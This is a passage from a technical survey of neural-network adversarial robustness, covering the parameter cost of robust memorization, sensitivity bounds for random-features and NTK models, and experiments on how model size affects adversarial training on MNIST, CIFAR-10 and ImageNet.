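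When distance is measured by the largest pixel change, Yu and colleagues showed that some data sets require a width of at least d if the balls nearly touch. Kim and colleagues later showed that a width of min(n − 1, d) is necessary for every ratio above 1/2.

These results seem to conflict with Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*. They prove that among networks narrower than d, a width of order log n is necessary and sufficient for a ratio that doesn't shrink as n grows. The ratio can still shrink as d grows, however. For Euclidean balls, a network of width k ≥ 7 can robustly memorize any data set with

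ρ ≤ 0.15 · √((k − 6)/d) · n^(−2/(k − 6)).

Both factors come from projecting the data onto about k dimensions. A random projection shrinks typical distances by √(k/d) but leaves the radius of a ball unchanged, so the original ratio has to be below about √(k/d). Among the roughly n²/2 pairs of points, a few end up closer still, by a factor of about n^(−2/k). A width of order log n keeps this second factor constant. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, a width of 50 achieves a ratio of only about 0.011.

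Egosi and colleagues show that for some data sets, no network of width k < d can exceed a ratio of 4,832·n^(−2/k). The robustness of a width-12 network, like the one that memorizes n points with √n parameters, must therefore fall at least as fast as n^(−1/6) once n is large enough. Because the constant is so large, the bound rules out only widths of 1 and 2 with 50,000 points.

### The cost at each radius

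Kim and colleagues combine these arguments into bounds for every ratio. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and counts all entries of the weight matrices. The last two columns give the total for n = 10,000 and d = 100 at one ratio from each range.

| Ratio ρ | Some data sets need | Enough for any data set | Example ρ | Need | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(n√d) | √n + d | √n + d | 0.00001 | 200 | 200 |
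| 1/(n√d) to 1/√d | √n + d | n·d^(1/4)·√ρ + d | 0.001 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 1/√d to √(1 − 1/d) | ρ²·d·min(n, d) + √(n/(1 − ρ²)) + d | n·d²·ρ⁴ + d | 0.5 | 2,700 | 6.3 million |
| Above √(1 − 1/d) | d·min(n, d) + √(nd) | n·d² | 0.999 | 11,000 | 100 million |

At the smallest ratios, robust memorization takes no more parameters than ordinary memorization. The network projects the inputs onto about log n dimensions, divides the projected space into a grid and assigns each cell a whole number. If every ball fits inside one cell, the network only needs to memorize the label of each occupied cell, which takes about √n parameters.

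Larger balls cross the boundaries between cells, so the network memorizes the points in groups, shifting the grid for each group to fit its balls inside the cells. Balls from the other groups may still cross a boundary, and the network can misclassify points in a thin layer there because ReLU networks are continuous. Kim and colleagues can make the misclassified share of each ball as small as they like, but not zero. This makes the result weaker against adversaries, who look for the worst point in the ball rather than a typical one. A network with neurons that can jump from 0 to 1 would avoid these mistakes with the same number of parameters.

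The ratios at which robustness takes no extra parameters are also too small to matter for images. With the constants restored, the first range ends at 1/(5n√d), which for MNIST is a ratio of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and a radius of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Changing one pixel by one of its 255 brightness steps moves an image more than 16,000 times that radius. The second range ends at a radius of 0.0145, and changing 14 pixels by one step each moves an image farther than that.

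Practical perturbations therefore fall in the range where the bounds are furthest apart. Much of the gap comes from how parameters are counted. If only nonzero weights count, on the order of nd are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, that is about a million instead of 6.3 million at ρ = 0.5 and 100 million near ρ = 1. The lower bound also allows weights of unlimited precision.

When d is at least n, the bound on the first layer alone becomes ρ²·nd, which has the same order as the law of robustness for a fixed ratio. Kim and colleagues state in the abstract of the conference version that, in this case, their upper and lower bounds match at every ratio, up to logarithmic factors.

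### Robustness on new inputs

Protecting the training points is much easier than protecting every input that might come up. Suppose that the inputs lie in the unit cube and the two classes, A and B, are at least 2ε apart. The function

(dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B))

then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε and classifies every input correctly under perturbations smaller than ε. So a smooth and robust classifier exists. But Li and colleagues prove that a network may need exponentially many parameters in d to represent one, even when a linear function separates the classes perfectly.

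Their example starts with a grid of K^(d−1) points on a hyperplane through the middle of the cube, where K is about 1/(2ε). They nudge each point up or down in an arbitrary pattern and label it by the direction of the nudge. A linear classifier that checks which side of the hyperplane an input is on labels every nudged point correctly. But an adversary can move each input back to its grid point. A robust classifier therefore has to give the correct label at all K^(d−1) grid points, and because the labels are arbitrary, it has to memorize the whole pattern.

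A ReLU network then needs at least order (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters to bring the robust test error below a fixed constant. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁹¹. The result extends to any model class whose VC dimension is at most a fixed power of the number of parameters.

Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy because of this limit on what networks can represent, not because of the training algorithms. Their theorem is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that some distributions are this hard. In the example with d = 784, there are 5⁷⁸³ possible inputs with unrelated labels, so even a model of unlimited size could not learn the pattern from a realistic training set. Handwritten digits are clearly easier. Bubeck and Sellke discuss MNIST networks with about three million parameters that reach roughly 95% robust accuracy.

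Real images may be easier because they lie near a surface of k dimensions, with k much smaller than d. For certain surfaces, Li and colleagues reduce the sufficient size to an exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. They also prove a lower bound of order

(2ε·√(d/k))^(−k/2).

With k = 10 and d = 784, this is about 5,700 for ε = 0.01, but for ε = 0.1 it is below 1, so it rules out nothing. Both bounds also consider only perturbations that stay on the surface, while a real attacker can also use ones that leave it.

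The results differ in what they protect and in which data they cover. In the table, sizes leave out constants and logarithms.

| Question | Data | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How large must a model be to fit noisy labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant? | Random inputs with isoperimetry | At least nd (Bubeck and Sellke) |
| How large must a two-layer network be to fit random labels with nearly the smallest Barron norm? | Random inputs | About n/d neurons, no more than for any fit (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues) |
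| How many nonzero weights are enough to protect every training point up to nearly half the class separation? | Any data set, largest pixel change | nd (Yu and colleagues) |
| How does the cost of protecting training points depend on the radius? | Worst-case data set | From √n + d for tiny radii to at least √(nd) + d·min(n, d) when the balls nearly touch (Kim and colleagues) |
| How large must a network be to classify new inputs robustly? | Worst-case distribution | Exponential in d (Li and colleagues) |

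## Whether training finds the smooth solution

Even if a model has the roughly nd parameters needed to fit noisy data smoothly, training may produce a steeper fit. For most networks, nobody can calculate in advance which function training will produce. The calculation is possible for models whose output is linear in the trainable parameters, because training them amounts to solving linear equations.

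### Two models that train like linear regression

In a random-features model, the hidden weights vⱼ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights θⱼ in

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ · ψ(vⱼ·x), j = 1, …, m,

so p equals the number of neurons m.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) model is a network linearized at its starting weights. Suppose training moves the hidden weight vector wⱼ to wⱼ + uⱼ and leaves the output weight aⱼ alone. For small uⱼ, the output changes by about

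Σⱼ aⱼ · ψ′(wⱼ·x) · (uⱼ·x).

The NTK model uses this expression for changes of any size. Its parameters are the md numbers in the vectors uⱼ, so p = md. The model approximates a real network well in lazy training, where the weights hardly move from their starting values. Very wide networks train lazily if the starting weights have a suitable scale.

Both models are weighted sums of p fixed features. If p is above n, many choices of weights fit the data, and gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that does. The resulting function is

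f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · K(xᵢ, x),

where the kernel K(x, x′) adds up the products of the features of x and x′, and the coefficients cᵢ solve the n equations f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. As the number of neurons grows, K (suitably rescaled) approaches a fixed limit, and so does the fitted function. From then on, extra neurons only reproduce that function more precisely. If the limit is steep, no number of neurons will help.

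### Random features stay steep

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, define the sensitivity of f at a new input z as

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖.

An adversary who moves z by a small fraction δ of its length changes the output by at most about δ·S(z). A model counts as robust here if S(z) stays bounded as n and d grow. For inputs of length 1, S(z) is the slope at z, so L is at least S(z) but may be much larger.

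In the theorem on random features, S(z) is at least of order n^(1/6) with high probability, however large m is. The theorem assumes noisy labels and isoperimetric inputs on a sphere. The number of neurons must be much larger than n and d, and n must be well below d^(3/2). The activation must be smooth, with a nonzero average slope when its input is Gaussian.

The proof uses the fact that the trained function is linear in the labels, so its gradient at z is A·y, where y is the vector of labels and the matrix A depends only on the inputs and the hidden weights. Independent noise in the labels makes the norm of this gradient at least about σ/2 times the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Bombari and colleagues write A as the product of an "interaction matrix", which relates the features at z to those at the training points, and the inverse of the kernel matrix. The interaction matrix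 and the kernel matrix both grow in proportion to m, so m cancels.

For n between d and d^(3/2), the remaining bound is of order d/√n, minus a correction of order √(n/d). The two terms reach the same order at n = d^(3/2), hence the condition on n. For smaller n, d/√n is larger than n^(1/6). With the dimensions of CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000, d = 3,072), d/√n is about 14 and n^(1/6) about 6. With 15 billion random features, √(nd/p) would be only 0.1. MNIST falls outside the theorem because its 60,000 images exceed d^(3/2), which is about 22,000.

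The steepness comes from the linear part of the features. If ψ has a nonzero average slope, every feature ψ(vⱼ·x) contains a multiple of vⱼ·x, and the fit with the shortest weight vector uses these terms to match some of the noise. A linear function has to be steep to match noise. For 400 random labels in 1,000 dimensions, the least steep linear fit has a slope of about 26. The quadratic function Σᵢ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)² fits the same labels almost exactly, with a slope of about 1.3 at a typical new input.

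### Even activations

An even activation, with ψ(−t) = ψ(t), has an average slope of zero, so the linear part disappears. For NTK models with such activations, Bombari and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sensitivity. They set the output to zero at the start by giving the neurons in each pair the same hidden weights and opposite output weights. If m is at most of order d, and md exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, S(z) is at most of order

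log m · (√(n/m) + n/m).

Once m reaches n, and so p reaches nd, this is √(nd/p) up to a logarithmic factor, the same rate as the law's lower bound on L. So these models become robust at typical inputs at about the size where the law first allows a smooth fit.

The proof covers this case only when n is at most of order d, because m has to be at least n and at most of order d. CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training images as dimensions, and MNIST has 77 times as many.

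Bombari and colleagues also consider the result to settle the companion conjecture, that networks with m neurons can reach L ≈ √(n/m), for their slightly different measure. But the conjecture concerns networks with between about n/d and n neurons, and the new bound reaches √(n/m) only when m is of order n or more, where a smooth fit is already easy to construct. When m is well below n, the bound is n/m up to a logarithmic factor, the same order Bubeck and colleagues had already achieved for L itself by giving each neuron a group of points.

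Even activations also limit what an NTK model can learn, because the model gives x and −x the same output. If the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate and the inputs are symmetric around zero, x and −x are equally likely and have opposite labels. The model can fit the training labels smoothly, but its expected squared error on new data is at least 1, no better than always predicting 0.

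In experiments, Bombari and colleagues compared ψ(t) = tanh(t), which has a positive average slope, with ψ(t) = t². They used Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000 and n = 400, 800 or 1,600, and averaged over ten trials. For random features, as the model grew, the sensitivity levelled off with tanh but kept falling with t². The NTK model showed the same pattern, with tanh levelling off at a value about ten times higher than with t². The difference also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it doesn't depend on the inputs being Gaussian.

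### What memorization costs at typical inputs

Dohmatob measures steepness by the root-mean-square slope over the whole sphere. Fits made of very narrow cones can keep this average tiny, but he proves that random-features and NTK models can't in several regimes. Up to logarithms, their average slope is at least

(σ² − training error) · √n

for infinitely wide models when n is below d. This covers ReLU and tanh but not the even activation |t|, which again has no linear part. The same bound holds for random features when m is proportional to d. It is tight for ReLU random features, because the interpolating fit with the shortest weight vector reaches order √n.

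For NTK models with m proportional to d and n at least of that order, the lower bound on the average slope is only √(n/m), which is √(nd/p). Dohmatob takes this as a sign that the original conjecture may hold for networks trained by gradient descent. But the actual slope can be higher than the bound, and a ReLU model's slope can't keep falling with it as the model grows. When n is below d, the model's infinitely wide limit still has an average slope of order √n or more. This fits the plateau that Bombari and colleagues saw with tanh.

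Another of his theorems covers any hidden weights, including trained ones, if a least-squares or ridge fit then sets the output weights. The average slope is then at least of order √(nd/m), multiplied by how far the training error is below the noise level and by a factor that measures how different the neurons are. One can compute this factor from unlabelled inputs. If some neurons nearly duplicate others, the factor is close to zero and the bound is weak.

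For a fixed data set, enlarging a model that is slightly too small to fit the data can also make it steeper before further growth makes it smoother. Dohmatob trained NTK models with 50 input dimensions and 40 neurons on up to 3,000 examples. The average slope rose sharply near 2,000 examples, where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. With tanh activation, it also peaked at 40 examples, the number of neurons. Test error peaked at the same points. A ridge penalty on the weights lowered the slope and removed the peaks, but made the fit less exact.

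### Adversarial training of random features

The results so far concern ordinary training. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) analyse random-features models trained on perturbed inputs. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, and each label is β·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where β has length 1. In both training and testing, the adversary can move an input by a distance of up to ε, a symbol that denotes the margin in the law. They derive an exact formula for the robust test error when m, n and d grow in proportion, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 agree closely with it.

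Without an adversary, the test error shows the usual double descent and is lowest for infinitely large models. With an adversary, the best size is often finite:

- With three examples per dimension and no label noise, for ε up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at some finite size with m above n and rises after that. The same happens with σ² = 0.5 for ε up to 0.05.
- With ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the error in one of their settings rises over the whole range of sizes they plot.
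- With three examples per dimension and ε of 1 or more, the error climbs to a peak at some m above n and then falls, but it always stays above the error of a model that outputs 0 everywhere.

The last finding is less surprising than it looks. The adversary can change β·x by ε, but the label stays the same, so even the true function β·x has a robust error of

σ² + 2εσ·√(2/π) + ε².

For σ² = 0.5 and ε = 1 this is 2.63, while predicting 0 gives 1.5. An adversary this strong causes a large error for almost any useful predictor, so the comparison with the zero predictor is not evidence against large models in particular. The results for small ε are better evidence that increasing model size can hurt.

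These results are compatible with the law. As Hassani and Javanmard point out, the law allows a small model to be smooth if it doesn't fit the noise. The target has only d coefficients, so when there are many examples per dimension, a model with far fewer than n parameters can approximate it. Hassani and Javanmard also note that the perturbations in their setting are small relative to the inputs, which have length about √d. In units where inputs have length 1, the adversary moves them by ε/√d, so a slope somewhat below √d/ε gives protection. For a fit with that slope, the law requires only about ε²n parameters, not nd. Some of the models they study are therefore large enough for the law to permit a sufficiently smooth fit, but the law doesn't imply that adversarial training of random features finds one, or that fitting the noise would reduce the error on new inputs.

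### Width, depth and starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study how a network's shape and starting weights affect its average robustness, measured as the expected first-order change in output under a random perturbation of the input. In d dimensions, moving an input in a random direction typically changes the output only about 1/√d as much as moving it the same distance in the worst direction. On MNIST, a network can look about 28 times more stable by this measure than it is against an adversary.

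For lazily trained ReLU networks with D layers of width m, they prove upper bounds under three common ways of choosing the starting weights. Under He initialization, which gives hidden weights a variance of 2/m, the bound per unit of perturbation is of order

√(D³m/d) · exp(−m/D³)

plus a term that doesn't depend on m. The bound first rises with width, then falls and levels off. Taken at face value, the formula peaks at m = D³/2, or a width of 4 for two layers and 500 for ten. It contains neither the number of examples nor the noise level, so the peak has nothing to do with whether the network can fit its data.

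Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 on MNIST. At each depth, sensitivity first rose and then fell as width increased. The rise is evidence that narrow networks become less robust as they widen, which an upper bound alone can't show. Two upper bounds from 2021 grew with width m like √m, which seemed to suggest that width hurts robustness. The new bound stays constant for very wide networks, so the √m growth came from looser proofs.

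Depth makes the bound worse under He initialization but better under LeCun initialization, which uses half the weight variance of He. Zhu and colleagues found the same opposite trends in their experiments. The improvement under LeCun initialization is partly due to scale. In a ReLU network without offsets, halving the variance of every layer's weights multiplies the starting function by a constant below 1, so its slope and outputs both shrink while the predicted classes stay the same. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks with this initialization are difficult to train.

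They also study two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, with starting weights so small that training changes them by a large factor. Early in training, their bound falls rapidly with the width m. For starting weights of size about 1/m² and n training examples, it is at most of order n/m^2.5 (ignoring a smaller term), provided m is much larger than n². With 100 examples, this is below 10⁻⁸. A function this flat at typical inputs probably hasn't fitted the labels yet, so the result is little evidence of how smooth the final fit is. The law, by contrast, assumes that the network has fitted the data.

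The starting function can also persist after training. In lazy training from a starting function f₀, gradient descent adds Σᵢ cᵢ·K(xᵢ, x) to f₀ so that the sum matches the labels. At inputs unlike the training data, this correction doesn't generally cancel f₀, so if f₀ is random and steep, the trained function can be steep too. This is why Bombari and colleagues start their NTK model with an output of zero.

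Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, present a theorem that, with unlimited data, a large starting function f₀ adds its own average squared slope to that of the trained model but leaves the test error unchanged. Both claims can't be true when m is at least d. Their formula for the test error gives zero in that case, and a model with zero test error equals the target function, so it has the same slope. In their quadratic model, the trainable part can cancel f₀ completely, so the added slope appears only with limited data or incomplete training.

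### Networks that learn their features

Training a whole network also changes its hidden features, which the linearized models keep fixed. Dohmatob and Bietti analyse one case exactly. The target is xᵀBx minus its average, where B is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, and the inputs are Gaussian. A network with m quadratic neurons trains on an unlimited stream of examples without label noise. It learns the best approximation to B that m neurons can represent, which keeps the m largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. They find that

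test error / variance of the target + average squared slope / average squared slope of the target = 1.

For these functions the average squared slope is twice the variance, so the equation only means that the learned part and the missing part add up to the whole target. If B has 100 equal eigenvalues and the network has 25 neurons, the network learns a quarter of the target. Its test error is 75% of the maximum and its average squared slope is 25% of the target's. With 100 neurons, the error is zero and the average squared slope equals the target's. Larger networks are steeper here because they learn more of a steep function. The law concerns the slope needed to fit noise, and this target has no noise.

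In other cases training misses a robust solution that the network could represent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on inputs that form clusters with nearly uncorrelated centres. The trained networks classify new inputs well but misclassify them after small perturbations, even when the networks are far larger than necessary and robust networks that fit the data exist. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) has a similar result in which the trained network isn't robust even at its training points.

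A linear classifier can predict well and still be fragile. Suppose the data form clusters around 100 perpendicular centres μⱼ of length 1, with labels yⱼ = ±1. The function w·x with w = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ is correct at every centre and gives new inputs near a centre the right label. But w has length 10, so moving a centre by slightly more than 0.1 can change its class. The centres are 1.4 apart, so a better classifier could keep the label the same within a radius of almost 0.7 around each centre.

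These results don't conflict with the law, which doesn't predict that large networks will be robust. But they weaken the case for enlarging ordinary networks to make them robust. The choice of activation may also matter. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal have proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of ReLU.

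Smorodinsky and colleagues themselves study how long gradient descent takes when it does head for the most robust solution. Their network has two neurons and a single input,

f(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0),

and the training set has two points, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Once the network classifies both points correctly, training gradually makes each neuron active at only one of them. The boundary then lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps t, because under the exponential loss the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. The boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of 1/ln t for almost all starting weights, and halving its distance from 0 takes roughly the square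 of the number of steps.

They call this rate prohibitively slow and think larger networks are highly unlikely to be faster, since the same dynamics could arise in part of a larger network. But the loss of robustness depends on the starting weights. If the numerator settles at 1 and the denominator is ln t, after a million steps the boundary is at 0.07 and the nearer training point is still 0.93 away, which is most of the possible margin.

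## Experiments that vary model size in adversarial training

Ordinary training rewards a network only for fitting the training points, so it can produce a fragile function even when a robust one exists. Adversarial training makes robustness part of the objective. Since 2017, several groups have used it on networks of different sizes to test whether larger ones become more robust.

### The objective

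Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

minimize over w: E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y) ].

Here w stands for the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss (usually cross-entropy) and S is the set of allowed perturbations. For images, S usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount r.

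The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training image, PGD starts at a random point within the allowed box and repeats the step

x ← proj( x + α·sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_w(x), y)) ),

where α is a small step size and proj moves any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to it. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. A theorem of Danskin justifies this for smooth losses: if the attack has found the worst perturbation, the gradient of the loss there is also the gradient of the maximum.

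A network has robustly memorized its training images if its adversarial loss is very small on every one, because it then gives the right label throughout a box around each image. The boundary between the classes has to pass around whole boxes instead of points. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points in the plane that a straight line separates. The same line cuts through some of the squares around the points, so a robust boundary has to bend. For n random points in d dimensions, a boundary that avoids the balls of a fixed Euclidean radius around them requires on the order of nd parameters of ordinary precision. Images are far from random, so the extra capacity they require has to be measured in experiments.

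### The jump on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They built larger networks by repeatedly doubling all three numbers. Most of the weights lead into the fully connected layer (about 12,500 in the smallest network), so each doubling roughly quadruples the parameter count. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3.

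Trained on clean images, even the small networks classified digits accurately. Under PGD training, they gave every image the same class. As Bubeck and Sellke read the published curves, robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, then climbs slowly to about 95% at 3 million. Larger networks also had lower loss on the adversarial training images. This loss measures how well they fit the training task, which is what the law of robustness concerns.

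The slow climb of about 5 points after the jump is not much larger than the difference between two attacks on the same network. Mądry and colleagues' main MNIST network, which has about 3 million parameters, scored 93.2% against a single run of 40 attack steps and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 different starting points.

The collapse of the small networks is also weaker evidence about capacity than it seems. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, whatever the attacker does. Suppose another network classifies half the images correctly under attack, but gives the right digit a probability of only 0.1% on the other half. Its average loss is at least 3.4, which is worse than the first network's loss despite its 50% robust accuracy. The second network could lower its loss by being less confident, but training may reach the constant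 prediction first.

*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) supports this reading. It uses networks of the same general design, the smallest with only half as many filters and units as Mądry and colleagues' smallest, and a modified adversarial objective. Only one of these models collapsed. It was the smallest network, under a setting that leaves images unperturbed if the network already misclassifies them. The collapse therefore depends on the objective as well as on size. (Avoiding collapse doesn't by itself mean reaching high robust accuracy.)

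Part of the robust solution is also simple. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their 3-million-parameter network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter, followed by a ReLU, sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. If the threshold is above 0.3, this removes any allowed perturbation of a black pixel, and most of an MNIST image is black. Thresholding takes hardly any parameters, but it can't be the whole solution. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand and trained it on clean images, PGD fooled it on every test image.

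### A network ten times as wide on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues compared two residual networks on CIFAR-10, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. One network was ten times as wide as the other, so it had about a hundred times as many parameters. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the usual limit for this dataset. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

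| Training | Network | Clean images | Under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial | Narrow | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| Adversarial | Wide | 87.3 | 45.8 |

Widening the network without adversarial training barely helps against this attack. With adversarial training, it adds 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 7.9 points of clean accuracy. Under attack, the narrow network still correctly classifies 55% of the images it got right without the attack, compared with 52% for the wide network. The wide network therefore has higher robust accuracy only because it classifies more clean images correctly.

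In ordinary training, the same increase in width raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points, slightly more than the gain in robust accuracy. The results for these two networks don't fit Bubeck and Sellke's description of the experimental literature, where they say larger networks consistently help robustness far more than ordinary accuracy.

### Depth on ImageNet

The description fits ImageNet better. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers on adversarial images only, using the same recipe and 110 epochs for each. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps and tried to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong class. This attack is easier to resist than one that succeeds with any wrong class, so the scores are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

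Accuracy against a 2,000-step attack rose with depth, from 42.2% at 152 layers to 44.6% at 338 and 46.7% at 638. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points, compared with only 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training, where adding layers beyond 200 gave almost no further benefit.

Xie and Yuille suspect that even a 152-layer network underfits adversarial images, which is plausible, but they give no training errors to confirm it. As the adversarially trained networks grew from 152 to 638 layers, their clean accuracy also rose, from 62.1% to 67.2%, so the share of correct answers that survived the attack hardly changed (68% to 69%). As on CIFAR-10, most of the gain in robust accuracy came from classifying more unattacked images correctly.

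Training details affected the score as much as depth did. The 152-layer network scored 39.2% when trained on adversarial images alone, but 20.9% when each batch also contained clean images. Xie and Yuille attribute the gap to batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the batch. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, and a single set suits neither. Keeping the averages fixed for the last ten epochs raised the score from 39.2% to the 42.2% above. Halving the batch size added 1.1 points.

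The strength of the attack matters even more. One of their 101-layer networks, trained on a mixture of clean images and adversarial images from a 10-step attack, scored 50.2% against a 10-step attack and 0.8% against a 2,000-step attack. Comparing model sizes using only a short attack could therefore produce a meaningless ranking.

### Width and depth under one recipe

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained WideResNets (residual networks with an adjustable width multiplier) for CIFAR-10 at every combination of four depths and three widths. They tested the networks with a strong set of attacks. In each cell of the table, the first number is robust accuracy in percent after training on CIFAR-10 alone, and the second is robust accuracy after training with 500,000 more images from the web.

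| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.8 / 58.4 | 51.8 / 59.8 | 51.8 / 59.9 |
| 34 | 51.2 / 58.5 | 51.1 / 59.6 | 52.9 / 60.9 |
| 40 | 51.9 / 59.5 | 52.2 / 60.4 | 53.2 / 61.0 |
| 46 | 52.0 / 59.4 | 52.7 / 60.6 | 53.2 / 61.1 |

The smallest network has 36 million parameters. The largest has about seven times as many and scores 2.4 or 2.7 points higher. Gowal and colleagues trained the smallest network ten times, and its score varied by about a quarter of a point. The overall trend is therefore real, but some differences between neighbouring cells are noise. For the same number of parameters, adding depth also seems to help slightly more than adding width. The 46-layer network of width 15 and the 28-layer network of width 20 both have about 146 million parameters, and the deeper one scores 1.0 and 0.7 points higher.

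Their experiments with the smallest network let us compare the effect of size with the effects of other changes. The figures are for training on CIFAR-10 alone, except in the second row.

| Change | Effect on robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| About seven times as many parameters | +2.4 |
| 500,000 additional images | +7.6 |
| No penalty on large weights | −5.1 |
| 50 epochs instead of 200 | −3.6 |
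| 400 epochs instead of 200 | −0.6 |
| A gradual learning-rate schedule instead of a stepped one | −3.3 |
| Two attack steps in training instead of ten | −3.1 |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | +1.5 |

Any of these could hide or imitate an effect of size if it varied with size, as it often does between published models. Gowal and colleagues combined their improvements and raised the best published result without additional data from 53.7% to 57.2%. They gained 3.1 of these 3.5 percentage points with a network no larger than the previous record holder's, and the rest by enlarging the network from 186 to 267 million parameters.

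Keeping the recipe fixed isn't perfectly fair either, because the best number of epochs may depend on the size of the network. It rose from 200 to 400 when the additional images were used. Gowal and colleagues kept the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest, so robust overfitting affects the comparison less. But the grid contains only test results, so it doesn't show whether the larger networks fitted their training images better or merely generalized better.

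### Correct answers and stable answers

An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured the two conditions separately. They trained 34-layer WideResNets of widths 1, 5 and 10, which have about 0.5, 12 and 46 million parameters, to minimize

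loss on clean images + λ · (the increase in loss that an attack can cause).

Most of the experiments used TRADES, which replaces the second term with a related measure of how much the attack changes the network's output. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at λ = 6, which the original TRADES paper used, and at the best λ for each width. "Stable" is the percentage of test images whose predicted class, right or wrong, stays the same under attack.

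| Width | λ | Correct on clean images | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At regularization strength λ = 6, stability falls as width grows, and the widest network does no better than the width-5 network. Raising λ reverses that order. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are inherently less stable and need stronger regularization to benefit from their size.

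The second half of the conclusion is well supported, but the first half partly reflects the paper's definition of stability. The stable images include those that the network gets wrong both before and after the attack. Their share is the stable column minus the robust column, which at λ = 6 is 21.5% for width 1 and 13.1% for width 10. The narrow network looks more stable because it makes more mistakes, and an attack designed to lower the score of the right class is unlikely to change a wrong answer. The share of correct answers that survive the attack is 63% at width 1, 65% at width 5 and 64% at width 10.

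With the simpler objective of Mądry and colleagues, wider networks do lose stability. At λ = 1, the share of correct answers that survive the attack falls from 62% at width 1 to 59% at widths 5 and 10. The best λ again increases with width, from 1.25 to 1.75 to 2, and at these values the share is between 65% and 67% for all three networks. Since 2 was the largest value that Wu and colleagues tried, the width-10 network might do better with a larger one.

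With the best λ at each width, TRADES has almost exactly the same overall stability across widths, about 72%. Robust accuracy still rises by 8.4 points, as does clean accuracy. Nearly all the gain comes between widths 1 and 5, and the next fourfold increase in parameters adds less than a point.

Few researchers tune λ for their largest networks, because it takes a lot of compute. Trying six values took 72 GPU-hours at width 1 and 192 at width 10. Researchers commonly tune λ on a small network and reuse that value for large ones, which puts the large networks at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues propose adjusting λ during training to keep the ratio between the two parts of the objective at the value that worked best for a small network. At width 10, this method reached 56.5% robust accuracy in 50 GPU-hours, including the time spent tuning the small network.

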